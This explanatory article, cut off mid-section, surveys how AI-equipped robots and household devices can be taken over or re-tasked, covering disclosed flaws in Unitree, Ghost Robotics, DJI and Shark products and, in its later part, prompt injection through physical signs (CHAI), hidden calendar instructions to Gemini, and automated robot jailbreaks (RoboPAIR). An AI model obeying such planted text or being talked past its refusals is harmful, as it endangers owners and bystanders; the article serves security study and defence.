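# Taking Over the AI in a Device: Whether It Could Be Turned to Other Purposes, and How to Prevent It

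## What taking over the AI in a device means

Robots, vehicles and household appliances increasingly use general-purpose AI models, and many of these devices connect to a network. An embedded AI is a model that senses or acts through a particular device, whether it runs on the device, on the maker's servers (the "cloud") or partly on each. A takeover occurs when someone the owner has not authorised gains control of the device or the AI in it. Re-tasking is a kind of takeover in which the intruder makes the model do work it was not deployed for. For example, a model installed to tidy a kitchen might end up reading the owner's letters.

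Takeover has long been a problem in robotics, but re-tasking is new. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots, distinguishes three generations of machine. The earliest industrial robots repeated programmed movements in surroundings arranged to suit them. The second generation computed its own routes and grasps from mathematical models of the robot and the room, but could not interpret requests in ordinary language. The present generation can, because it runs foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad collections of text, images and other data. Intruders could always forge sensor readings or exploit badly protected communication links. The newer robots have those weaknesses as well as the weaknesses of the models.

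A robot arm on a kitchen worktop or in a workshop might have a camera, a microphone, a small computer in its base, a wireless link, and an account in the maker's cloud. The owner uses the account to give the arm orders from a phone, and the maker uses it to send new software. The computer runs a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns images and instructions into movements. Engineers usually make a VLA by taking a vision-language model (VLM), which accepts images and text and answers in text, and training it further on robot data. The numbers a model learns in training are its weights, and anyone who copies them has, for practical purposes, copied the model.

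### One instruction, from speech to movement

A robot's owner says "put the scissors in the drawer", and software turns the speech into text. Gong and colleagues divide a robot into seven modules, five of which handle the request in turn. The letter $t$ is the round number of the loop.

1. The perception module, $P$, turns the state of the surroundings, $s_t$, into an observation: $o_t = P(s_t)$. Here that is an image of a worktop, a pair of scissors and a closed drawer.
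2. The planning module, $G$, combines the instruction, $u$, with all observations so far and produces a plan: $p_t = G(u, o_{\leq t})$. Open the drawer, pick up the scissors, put them in, close the drawer.
3. The policy module, $\Pi$, derives the next action from the observations and the plan: $a_t = \Pi(o_{\leq t}, p_t)$. This might be a movement of the gripper, four centimetres towards the drawer handle.
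4. The kinematics module, $K$, works out how far each joint must turn, given the present state of the arm, $x_t$, and its physical limits: $c_t = K(a_t, x_t)$.
5. The execution module, $E$, drives the motors, which leaves the arm in a new state: $x_{t+1} = E(x_t, c_t)$.

The camera then takes another picture and the loop repeats. The other two modules support the whole loop. Middleware, $W$, carries messages between the parts; the Robot Operating System (ROS) is a common choice. External infrastructure, $I$, covers cloud services, remotely stored memory, outside tools and component suppliers.

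In this scheme a VLM usually fills the planning module, while a VLA covers both planning and policy. Combining the two is convenient but can weaken security. As Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a VLA that runs end to end may never expose its plan, so a person or program may have no list of steps to check before the arm moves. Some makers have moved far toward end-to-end control. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid robot in which a single neural system controls the whole body directly from camera pixels and other onboard sensors.

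The arm also does not necessarily take a new picture before each small movement. Many VLAs output actions in batches, called chunks. *VLA-HWBench* (2026), a study of how fast such models run on robot computers, reports that the model π0.5 needs 405 milliseconds per chunk, or 8.1 milliseconds per action, which implies chunks of fifty actions. In LIBERO, a common set of test tasks for robot models, each action takes 50 milliseconds. An arm that carried out the whole chunk at that pace would move for two and a half seconds based on one observation.

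### Where untrusted data enters

A trust boundary is a point where data from a less trusted source enters a part of the system with more authority. Gong and colleagues use the term broadly, for four nested layers: the model, the robot, its supporting infrastructure, and society at large. Finding which check was missing in a particular attack requires a finer division. Liu and colleagues provide one by identifying twelve places where an attacker can first gain access, nine of which apply directly to the arm.

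| Place in the arm | What can enter there | What it can go on to affect |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone and phone app | Requests from anyone who can speak or log in | The goal |
| Scene in front of the camera | Notes, labels and screens, which the camera captures correctly | The plan, if the model treats the words as orders |
| Camera and microphone signals | Light, sound or printed patterns that distort the signal | What the model registers as present |
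| Memory and retrieved documents | Old conversations, web pages, results from other tools | Plans, possibly over many tasks |
| Record of the arm's own state and of object positions | Forged joint angles or locations | Plan and movement |
| Interface between model and controls | Actions, program code, calls to built-in skills | The motors |
| Middleware, wireless link and cloud account | Messages, stolen logins | Potentially every module |
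| Supply of the model | Training data, altered weights, third-party components | The model's behaviour from the first day |
| Execution control | Motor commands, stop and freeze signals | The body itself |

The other three are communication with other robots, which a lone arm does not have, and the model's reasoning and its plans, which are internal to this arm's VLA.

Two rows of the table look alike but call for different remedies. Suppose a visitor leaves a card on the worktop with an order written on it. The camera works and the model reads the words correctly, but it wrongly treats them as having the owner's authority. This is prompt injection, in which someone places text, speech or images where a model will read them, so that it treats them as instructions. Suppose instead that the visitor sticks a patterned patch on the drawer, which makes the model mistake the drawer for something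 else. Sturdier perception would help here, because the image itself misled the model, but it would not help with the card. Liu and colleagues add that a filter for malicious wording would not solve the problem of the card either, because a polite sentence can still override what the owner asked for.

They classify each attack by the first boundary it crosses rather than by the damage it causes, which is the right approach for preventing attacks. The arm might throw the scissors on the floor because of a spoken order, the card, a forged joint angle or a message over the wireless link, and the missing check is in a different place in each case.

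### Where the model runs

The boundaries matter more or less depending on where the maker puts the model, and there are three main designs.

In one, the arm holds the whole model. GR00T N1.7, an open model from the chip company NVIDIA for humanoid and other robots, shows that this is practical. Jetson AI Lab's tutorial, *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor*, runs the model, which has 3 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), on a Jetson AGX Thor, an NVIDIA computer for robots with up to 128 gigabytes of memory. In the tutorial, the uncompressed model takes about 126 milliseconds to produce a chunk of actions, and a compressed version takes about 40. *VLA-HWBench* measured 119 milliseconds for the same model on the same type of computer, which supports the uncompressed figure, but the compressed figure comes only from the tutorial. Google DeepMind offers a comparable product,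 Gemini Robotics On-Device 2. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, presents it as a VLA that runs locally for work without a network connection, but doesn't give its size or the hardware it needs.

In the second design, the arm sends its camera images to a server and receives movements in return. The GR00T software already includes a program that serves the model this way. The weights stay with whoever runs the server, and the arm needs only a modest computer, but every chunk has to wait for the network, and a lost connection leaves the arm without a model. Chunks of fifty actions would help the arm tolerate some delay, but only a local model would let it keep working without a connection. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind makes robots independent of the cloud with Gemini On-Device* explains the appeal of the 2025 predecessor of Google's local VLA in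 the same way. The predecessor took 250 milliseconds from perception to action.

The third design splits the work between a large planner in the cloud and a smaller controller on the arm. Google currently offers both parts. Gemini Robotics ER 2 is a VLM that talks with people, breaks a request into steps, directs a VLA through them and tracks progress over several minutes. Developers reach it through Google AI Studio, an online service. A maker could use it to direct the local VLA, although Parada does not describe that pairing. NVIDIA is moving toward the same design. Its newest robot model, GR00T 2, has an interface that lets separate AI agents run its skills in sequence and recover from errors, as Docca (2026) reports in *Practice Makes Precise*. The planner and the controller may therefore come from different companies, and the plan, $p_t$, may cross the internet between them.

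An intruder who breaks into the arm's own computer therefore gains different things in each design. The model runs on top of ordinary software. Firmware stored in the device starts it and runs its hardware, and an operating system runs above the firmware. Root access is the highest level of control over the operating system. With root access to an arm of the first design, an intruder can expect to reach the model, the camera and the motors. In the cloud design, the intruder gets the images and control of the movements but not the model, which isn't stored on the arm. In the split design, the intruder can copy the small controller. If the arm also stores the login for the planner, the intruder can send questions to that far more general model at the owner's or maker's expense, without having a copy of it.

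### Four kinds of takeover

People use "takeover" for at least four events: commanding the body, changing the model's task, using the device's computer, and copying the weights. The arm shows that each can happen without the others.

An intruder on the kitchen's wireless network who can send messages to the middleware may be able to move the robot's joints directly, without going through the model. The model can keep producing sensible actions for the scissors while the motors carry out the intruder's commands, and its weights stay where they are.

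The visitor with the card, by contrast, has no access to the computer, cannot set a single joint angle and takes nothing away, but if the card works, the arm drops the scissors into the bin. The arm is still doing household tidying, though badly. Full re-tasking gives the AI a different purpose and need not involve any movement. For example, an intruder with the login for a cloud planner could have it summarise the letters on the worktop while the arm stays still.

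Third, root access lets an intruder run their own program on the arm's computer while the arm keeps tidying, perhaps a little more slowly. That program could even be another AI model. NVIDIA advertises that the Jetson Thor runs DeepSeek, Llama, Gemini and Qwen models locally, so an intruder who wants a language model on such a machine can install one instead of trying to repurpose the robot's VLA. So if a captured robot computer is writing text, that alone is not evidence that anyone has re-tasked the robot's model.

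Copying the weights may be the hardest of the four to notice, because the arm behaves exactly as before. The GR00T N1.7 files in Jetson AI Lab's tutorial come to about 6.5 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit-per-second connection can transfer in roughly nine minutes. After that, the intruder no longer needs the arm. NVIDIA publishes these weights, so a thief would gain only whatever further training the arm's maker had added. A maker whose model is secret could lose much more.

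One intruder could do all four, and an intruder with root access to an arm that holds its own model would naturally do so. But evidence for one is not evidence for another. For example, a researcher who steers a robot with a forged message has shown that the motors accept forged messages, but not what the robot's model could do under someone else's control.

### The worry about general models

An intruder can misuse a single-purpose controller only through the functions it was built for. If the kitchen arm had the controller of an early factory robot, an intruder could make it swing at the wrong moment or stop it, and someone might get hurt. But the intruder could not make that controller read a letter, because it cannot read. A general model may have abilities that its job doesn't require, and whoever takes it over might use them.

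Some of those abilities are physical. Docca reports NVIDIA's own figures, in which GR00T 2 completed 40 of 50 test tasks at least once without any demonstration of them. "At least once" is a lenient standard, but an arm sold for putting away cutlery could clearly hold a model able to do many other things with a gripper. Other abilities would not involve the body. The arm's VLA was developed from a VLM that answered in text, and a planner such as ER 2 still does.

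A robot's model may not keep all the general abilities of the VLM it was built on. Training on robot data can weaken them, and GR00T N1.7 runs with 12 of the 28 text layers of its VLM removed. The comparison also covers only the model. An intruder can use the computer that runs a single-purpose controller for other computing, whether or not it contains any AI.

Whether the worry holds, and how serious it is, therefore turns on several questions of fact:

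- Can an intruder reach the model at all, whether through the network, the maker's cloud, the things it reads or the data that trained it?
- Do abilities outside the job survive in the weights, and can anyone draw on them when the model's normal output is movement?
- Does a captured model, together with its camera, its motors and its place inside someone's home, offer anything that the intruder could not more easily download or rent?
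- Does the capture of one arm help with the next, or must the intruder start afresh in every kitchen?
- Could another AI system do the intruder's work, and so attempt far more devices than people have time for?
- Which protections would stop the intruder or limit the harm, and do makers build them in?

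## Entry through the network, the radio link and the maker's cloud

An intruder can reach the AI in a device through the ordinary software around the model: programs that listen for messages on the local network, a radio link for setting the device up, and a service on the maker's servers that relays the owner's orders. Since 2025 researchers have found ways into robot dogs, humanoids or vacuum cleaners through each of these. They sent messages that the software should have refused, and did not have to mislead a model to get in.

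Before obeying a message, software can check who sent it (authentication) and what that sender is allowed to do (authorisation). Some of the machines below did not authenticate senders at all. Others identified the sender correctly but let one customer command another customer's machine.

### Factory arms on shared networks

Makers originally designed industrial robot arms to work in isolation. The arm worked inside a cage, its controller sat on its own network, and presumably only employees could send it commands. Factories later connected the controllers to other networks so that staff could program them and suppliers could maintain them remotely. Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues investigated those connections in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (2017).

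For about two weeks, the team queried two search services that index machines visible on the internet, looking for the greetings sent by the main robot makers' file-transfer programs. They found 28 exposed robots. One controller had its login turned off, which gave anyone full access. The true number of exposed robots was probably higher, because the team searched for only one kind of service from a few makers. For ethical reasons, they did not connect to any of the machines. They also found 1,044 internet-facing routers of a brand that robot suppliers use for remote maintenance, though the search could not show how many had a robot behind them. Some suppliers instead linked their maintenance boxes through a private mobile-phone network. If a supplier configured that network badly, every factory with its robots could reach all the others. Makers of robot vacuums later made a similar mistake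 with far more machines.

In the laboratory, the team examined an arm from a major manufacturer and found flaws that let them take full remote control of its controlling computers. Such control is dangerous even if the arm has no AI to take over. The attacks they describe include making the arm's movements less precise and bypassing its safety measures.

The researchers also surveyed 50 specialists, of whom 20 replied. About 30% had robots reachable from the internet, 76% had never had a professional security assessment, and more than half did not consider an attack realistic. Twenty replies are too few to describe an industry, but they fit the original design, which assumed that nobody hostile would ever be on the network. Known flaws of this kind also stay unfixed for a long time in factories, because an update can mean stopping production and may introduce new faults.

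### Open services on the local network

The assumption remains in the middleware that carries messages between the parts of newer robots. Unitree, a Chinese company that sells comparatively cheap robot dogs and humanoids, uses a messaging standard called DDS in its Go2 dog. One program publishes messages under a named topic, and any program that subscribes to the topic receives them. This works well as long as every program on the network belongs to the robot.

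On the Go2 it was possible for a stranger's computer to join in. Laflamme (2026), in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, describes how he and a fellow researcher received a Go2 on 24 October 2025 and found the flaw two days later. The dog accepted programming messages from any computer on the same local network, without a login. A sender could store a program on the robot and attach it to a button on the handheld controller. When somebody pressed the button, the program ran with root access. NIST's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026), the entry for this flaw in the US government's vulnerability database, adds that the attachment survives a restart. (A CVE number identifies one publicly disclosed flaw.)

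When the pair reported this, Unitree asked them to repeat it on newer firmware, V1.1.11, where it failed because that version suppressed the relevant messages. But on the same day they found another way to reach the vulnerable code. Unitree's phone app stores ready-made actions in a database on the phone, and the robot ran whatever the app sent, so they only had to alter the database. Unitree had blocked the first route but had not fixed the vulnerable component, which still ran unvetted programs as root.

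Unitree issued a fix for the phone route, CVE-2026-27510, in firmware V1.1.13 on 24 February 2026, and began reviewing the scripts that users upload to its marketplace more strictly. The network flaw is harder to close, and Laflamme expects it to stay open on the EDU version of the Go2 because of what that version is for. EDU buyers presumably want to program the robot themselves and pay partly for an interface that accepts programs, though that interface could still require a password.

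Unitree's G1 humanoid had a similar vulnerability, one of two in the G1 EDU that Laflamme published on 27 August 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists three weaknesses behind it. A service passed messages from the local network to the robot's internal middleware without authentication. Any program on the robot could read a key that should have been private. And the upload function of the robot's chatbot, which lets a user give it reference documents, did not confine files to the chatbot's own folder, so a file could end up where another service would run it as root. The attack used an AI feature but did not involve the chatbot's model, so filtering what the chatbot reads or answers would not have stopped it.

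The root access was to the G1's "Locomotion PC". According to Xakep (2026), a Russian security magazine, that computer controls the camera, the speaker and the motors, so an intruder who controls it effectively controls the whole robot. Laflamme infers that someone with root access could spy on people, disable collision detection, or replace the on-board image-recognition models with altered ones. An ordinary software flaw therefore matters for the AI, because an intruder can reach a model's files without ever giving the model an input.

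The Vision 60, a four-legged robot from the American company Ghost Robotics, needed less ingenuity. Armed forces and security teams use it. In July 2026 INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) listed three flaws in version 5.5.0 of its control app:

- Anyone on the robot's own Wi-Fi network could open its administration page without a login, watch the cameras, steer the robot, change its sensor settings and trigger the emergency stop.
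- Someone with a modified copy of the app could join a session while the real operator was using the robot, and go unnoticed.
- The robot and the app did not verify cryptographically that messages came from each other, so an attacker on the local network could disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control.

The robot treated anyone on its Wi-Fi network as authorized. The first flaw gives an intruder control of the robot's body and cameras without root access or any contact with an AI model. The third may be worse for bystanders, because an operator who has lost the connection can no longer rely on the app to stop the robot. INCIBE's notice reported no solution, and an account from December 2026 still cited it. Wi-Fi may not be the only way to reach the robot. ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2025-41108* (2025), on a flaw in earlier Vision 60 firmware, lists both Wi-Fi and the 4G mobile network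 as ways to connect to it remotely.

### The wireless set-up channel

An attacker on the local network has usually had to get past a Wi-Fi password first. The set-up channel has no such barrier, because its purpose is to deliver that password. A new kitchen arm needs the network's name and password to join the owner's Wi-Fi, so the owner's phone sends them over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link. The arm has never connected to this phone before, so it needs some way to distinguish the owner's phone from a neighbour's.

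In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, a flaw in Unitree's method that affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes two missing checks. The robots encrypted their set-up messages, but Unitree had written the keys into the firmware, and Makris had already published them in July. A robot accepted a phone as an authorised user's if it encrypted one fixed word with those keys, which anybody could now do. The robot then took the Wi-Fi name and password from the phone and passed them to its operating system without checking what they contained, so it ran any command in that text as root.

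This second mistake resembles the card on the worktop, since in both cases text that should only be content acts as an order. But ordinary software has a well-known remedy, because programmers can pass incoming text along as data and keep it away from anything that runs commands. Fixing the first mistake means giving each robot its own secret, because a key shared by all the robots no longer protects any of them once somebody has extracted it.

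One piece of research applied to four Unitree products because, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), all the company's models run firmware from the same original code. The researchers who found the flaw called it wormable, meaning that one compromised robot could find others within Bluetooth range and compromise them without human help. Their published demonstration only restarted a robot. Makris said that a more capable attacker could hide a program in the robot's start-up routine that would send out data and block new firmware, including any that would fix the flaw.

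Unitree handled the report badly. Makris and Finisterre first wrote to the company in May 2025 and stopped getting answers in July. They published on 20 September, when the flaws were still in the firmware. Nine days later the company announced that it had completed "the majority of the fixes" and would release them soon. The statement, as IEEE Spectrum quotes it, gives no version number that owners could use to check whether a robot was safe. Makris was particularly worried about a Go2 that police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing, and said the force ignored his attempt to warn it. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and keep the robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network. He said owners would have to hack the robots to secure them properly.

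The second of Laflamme's August 2026 flaws in the G1 EDU, CVE-2026-76640, begins on the same channel. He called the research UniBLEed. A stranger now needed the particular robot's key, and Unitree's way of protecting it seemed sound in principle. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) explains that the G1 would give any nearby device, without pairing, a package containing its encrypted key. Only Unitree's cloud could decrypt the package, so the phone app forwarded it there and received the key in return.

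The cloud checked that the request came from a Unitree account, but not that the account owned the robot. Anyone could open a free account and obtain the key of a nearby G1. The Bluetooth link and the encryption worked as Unitree intended, but the company's servers lacked this authorisation check. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) describes an attacker without credentials, which seems only loosely true of this route, because the attacker needed a Unitree account, although any customer's would do.

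The key opened the robot's Wi-Fi set-up functions, which contained another flaw, a buffer overflow. The program set aside a fixed amount of memory for incoming text but did not check the text's length, so text that was too long overwrote the memory next to it. Laflamme used the overflow, together with the other flaw he had found, to gain root access to the Locomotion PC.

Reports that the attack can spread from robot to robot rest on a small test. Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four G1 robots, according to Xakep, but tested the spread between only two, in one room. The test shows that a compromised G1 could attack a neighbour automatically. It is weak evidence of how an outbreak would grow through a warehouse or a campus, with walls, distance and robots on different firmware.

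The test also depended on Unitree's cloud not checking who owned the robot. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that Unitree added this check in July 2026, before Laflamme published, and that the demonstration no longer works as he performed it. An attacker now needs an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier.

An owner can be fairly confident about the cloud check, but less so about the firmware. At the end of August The Hacker News could not confirm any version that fixed either flaw. Xakep reported that Unitree had prepared patches for most of the problems but had not made clear whether users could get them. By December Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) had a version number from Laflamme. Firmware 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme, the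 person best placed to confirm this independently, had not tested it.

Unitree's conduct had improved a good deal in the meantime. It opened a formal programme for reporting flaws in November 2025, and Laflamme found its security staff prompt and professional, though too few. Unitree paid him at least $5,000 for the G1 research. However, its update system still had a weakness in February 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) records that outsiders could obtain the key material protecting firmware updates and alter an update so that a robot would still accept it. Nobody had then publicly documented a way to insert an altered update into the update process.

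### One account, thousands of devices

UniBLEed required someone to stand near the robot. A flaw in the cloud service that relays orders can remove even that condition.

In early 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new robot vacuum, a Romo from the Chinese drone maker DJI, with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the phone app communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the token that identified his vacuum. When he connected, the servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, according to *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He could have watched through their cameras, listened through their microphones and assembled floor plans of strangers' homes, but he reported the flaw instead.

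The Romo and DJI's servers communicate through MQTT, a messaging system common in household devices. Each vacuum publishes messages under its own topics, and a central server, the broker, delivers them to whoever has subscribed. An owner's app should be able to subscribe only to the topics of the owner's vacuum. According to DroneXL (2026), DJI's broker verified that a client belonged to a genuine customer but didn't limit which topics it could read, so any customer could read the messages from every vacuum.

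The figure of 7,000 counts the machines that the flaw exposed, not homes that somebody spied on. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* (2026) reproduces a post of 11 February that puts the number of exposed machines above 10,000 and says the flaw also allowed control of their movement.

DJI's account of the repair changed over several weeks. According to the report that Digitpatrox reprints, DJI first told the technology site The Verge that it had resolved the issue the previous week, when it had done so only in part. The post of 11 February confirmed a fix on the servers, while TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo* still described the repair as incomplete. By March, DJI considered the matter fixed and had promised $30,000 to the person who found the flaw, according to DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands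 of homes* (2026). OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents, also records a fix.

An intruder can control a vacuum's wheels, camera and microphone by sending messages through a broker, without breaking into the computer inside it. A flaw in Shark vacuums gave access to the computer as well. A researcher who publishes as tokay0 took apart a Shark vacuum and found the digital certificate that identified it to its maker's cloud, hosted by Amazon Web Services. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) compares the intended design to a private inbox for each vacuum. But SharkNinja, the maker, had given every certificate permission to read from and write to the inboxes of all the other Shark devices in the same Amazon region, one of 39 areas into which Amazon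 divides its data centres.

A certificate from one vacuum could therefore run commands as root on another. Tom's Hardware's *Shark robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* reports that this exposed live camera feeds, stored maps of homes, and Wi-Fi passwords in readable form. Root access to a vacuum also puts an intruder on the home's local network, where they could reach an open service like the Go2's.

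The numbers reported for this flaw were much larger than those for the Romo. Tokay0 tested the takeover on two vacuums he had bought, using the certificate from the first to control the second. Separately, he spent a day observing traffic in one Amazon region, where over 1.5 million serial numbers of Shark devices appeared. About 674,000 of the devices responded in a way that he associated with the remote-command feature. Modern Robotics & A.I. cautions that this does not mean 674,000 vacuums were hacked. The evidence supports one successful takeover, though a very large number of other machines might have been vulnerable to the same attack.

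Tokay0 reported the flaw on 1 March 2026. According to CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), SharkNinja acknowledged the report that month but had still not fixed the flaw after the customary 90 days, and tokay0 published his findings on 13 July. His own record dates the fix to 20 July, and SharkNinja describes the problem as "completely addressed". The fix came four and a half months after the report, and the delay was apparently not because the repair was difficult.

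A company can fix a fault in its central service without owners having to install anything. SharkNinja did this when it changed the permissions on its own side, and Unitree did it when it added an ownership check in July. A fault in firmware stays in each robot until that robot is updated, and an owner who keeps the robot in a cupboard may never install the update. But a central service also makes every device depend on one company's settings, and while those are wrong, someone who buys a single vacuum has what they need to try to access everyone else's.

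### What a count of flaws can show

Such cases might be a few unlucky products. A database that went online on 2 December 2026 gives a wider view. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group with ties to the DEF CON hacker conference, collected publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports its first analysis, with data up to 16 November:

| Finding | Records | Share |
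|---|---|---|
| Attack possible over a network or from nearby, all assessed records | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| Attack possible over a network with no login and no action by the user, robots only | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Confirmed evidence of a fix, robots only | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Possible serious effect on physical safety, robots only | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

Only 8 of the 1,134 flaws required someone to touch the hardware. Another 229 presumably need an attacker who can already run something on the machine. In AI software, 90% of the flaws had a confirmed fix, a much higher share than in robots. The safety figure is the group's own judgement and isn't based on actual attacks.

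The group built the database with help from VicOne, which sells security products for robots. VicOne also supported the group's programme at DEF CON in August 2026, which VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* (2026) describes as vendor-neutral. According to The Robot Report (2026), it ran a contest there in which researchers tested how digital attacks could change a robot's behaviour. VicOne offers makers services that find weaknesses in their robots before and after sale, so it benefits if makers worry about such weaknesses. Anybody can check a public flaw record, so this interest doesn't make the entries suspect, but it is a reason to be more careful with figures that depend on the compilers' judgement, such as the 81.

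Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues (2019) presented an earlier collection of flaws in *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)*. They argued that such databases help researchers disclose flaws responsibly and make vendors more willing to repair them. But a catalogue does not measure how often attackers succeed, or even how many robots are vulnerable. Calculating a rate of attack would require the number of attacks in some period and the number of robots in use, neither of which is in a list of flaws.

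The way flaws get recorded also distorts the totals. Researchers examine what they can get, and Mayoral-Vilches gives price and availability as the main reasons so many study Unitree. A maker whose robots cost too much for an independent researcher may have a short list of flaws because nobody has looked. Records also differ in how much they cover. One record, CVE-2025-35027 from the UniPwn research, covers four robot models, while the Vision 60's app alone has three records. The totals also count a flaw in a robot that sold fifty units the same as one in a vacuum that sold a million.

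Even the figure for fixes needs care, because "no confirmed evidence of a fix" covers both robots that makers have abandoned and robots they have quietly repaired. The G1 firmware of September 2026 could be counted either way, depending on whether whoever compiles the figure accepts a reported fix that the finder has not tested. Still, if the share for robots is anywhere near half, many owners cannot tell whether their machine is safe, which is a problem even if some of those machines have been repaired.

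There are almost no public reports of actual attacks on these products. CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication Bypass and RCE* (2026) marks the G1's Bluetooth flaw as absent from the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. INCIBE marks all three Vision 60 flaws as not exploited, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the Shark flaw. This is only mildly reassuring, because victims may not notice an attack. If an intruder only watches through a vacuum's camera, the vacuum still cleans as usual.

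## Redirecting the model through its inputs or its training

A stranger can still redirect a robot arm that has no open services, no shared keys and correct cloud permissions. They can put instructions where the model will read or hear them, show it an image computed to steer it, or plant a hidden behaviour in its weights during training. In each case the robot's software runs as its programmers intended, and no password leaks.

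### Instructions placed in the surroundings

The kitchen arm may obey a visitor's card because of the way a vision-language model combines its inputs. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write the process as

$$y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p))$$

Here $I$ is the camera image and $p$ is the text prompt, which contains the task. The vision encoder $f_v$ and the tokenizer $f_t$ turn them into lists of numbers of the same kind, and the language model $f_l$ processes both together to produce the output $y$. This lets the model connect the word "drawer" with the drawer in the picture. But it also means that an order written on a card reaches $f_l$ in much the same form as an order from the owner, and the formula does not include who wrote the words. Speech has the same problem, because the arm's software turns it into text first, and the transcript does not show who spoke unless the maker adds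 a step to check.

The remedy that would have protected Unitree's Wi-Fi set-up can't be applied to a language model, because everything the model receives goes into one calculation. Developers can label words from the camera as untrusted and train the model to give them less weight, but this only makes the model less likely to obey them. The model also can't ignore written words altogether, because a self-driving car has to obey a stop sign and a kitchen arm should heed the warning on a bottle of bleach. So the model has to decide which words carry authority based on a scene that an attacker can alter.

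Simply holding up a sign often fails. Burbano and colleagues show a driving system that used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, approaching a crossing with pedestrians on it. Two signs with different wording told it to go ahead, and it correctly stopped both times. When they changed only the second sign's colours, the system decided to drive on.

They therefore built a method, CHAI, that searches for the wording and the appearance together. It assembles a dictionary of candidate phrases, uses another AI model to help write the signs, and varies their colour, font, size and position. The attacker knows roughly what the vehicle will see but not the exact picture its camera will take, so the method looks for a sign that works on many images of similar scenes. In symbols, it looks for a wording $vp$ and an appearance $\theta$ such that

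$$f(p, g(I; vp, \theta)) = y^t$$

for as many images $I$ as possible, where $f$ is the whole model, $g$ adds the sign to the image, and $y^t$ is the output the attacker wants.

The attacker never touches the vehicle or its computer and does not need the model's weights. They must know the task and standing instructions the maker gave the model, and be able to test signs on the same model beforehand. Burbano and colleagues argue that such instructions often appear in product documentation or leak. A rooftop owner could paint the sign on the roof for passing drones, or show it on a screen and delete it afterwards.

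| Task | Where tested | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing where a drone makes an emergency landing | Simulation | 72.8% |
| Driving, with a system called DriveLM | Simulation | 81.8% |
| Tracking an object from the air, with CloudTrack | Simulation | 95.5% |
| Driving a small robotic vehicle | Real vehicle | 87% or more |

These are the best results for each task, so a typical sign would do worse. Still, the signs usually kept working outside the cases used to design them, with an average transfer rate above 70%, and they worked in English, Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English. In some uses CHAI was up to ten times as effective as SceneTAP, an earlier method that designs a sign for one image in a single attempt. The real-vehicle result matters most for an owner, because glare, distance and camera angle could have made the signs unreadable but evidently did not.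 All four systems have a model that writes a decision in text before anything moves, so the results are weaker evidence about a VLA like the kitchen arm's, which goes straight from images to movement.

An attacker can redirect a model from a distance by hiding instructions in text it will read. *Invitation Is All You Need* (Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair, 2025) demonstrated this on Gemini, Google's AI assistant, with instructions hidden in a calendar invitation. When the owner later asked about coming appointments, Gemini read the invitation, and the hidden instructions could make it operate lights, shutters and a boiler in the owner's home. Gemini had permission to read the calendar and operate the devices, but there was no check that an order to a device came from the owner rather than from something Gemini had read.

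Old conversations, retrieved documents and messages from other robots can carry instructions in the same way. Researchers have paid these routes comparatively little attention. Liu and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks up to August 2026 and found that most of the work concerned perception and the interface between model and controls, while memory was among the neglected areas. They caution that the number of papers reflects research interest, not danger. A stored instruction could well be worse than a sign in one respect, because it can come back in later tasks, while a sign stops working once the robot drives past it.

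### Talking the model out of its refusals

The visitor with the card needs the model to mistake them for someone with authority. In a jailbreak, the attacker instead gives the order openly but words it so that the model does something its developers trained it to refuse.

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, automated the search for such wording. They started from PAIR, an existing method for chatbots in which one language model writes a request, the target answers, and another model scores the answer from one (harmless) to ten (a successful jailbreak). The first model then uses the score to write a better request. PAIR did not suit robots well because it tended to produce requests for tutorials, or answers that called functions the robot did not have. The new version, RoboPAIR, gives the attacking model a description of the robot's functions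 and adds another model to score whether the robot could run the code in the answer. It stops when both scores are high enough, and the experiments limited it to ten rounds.

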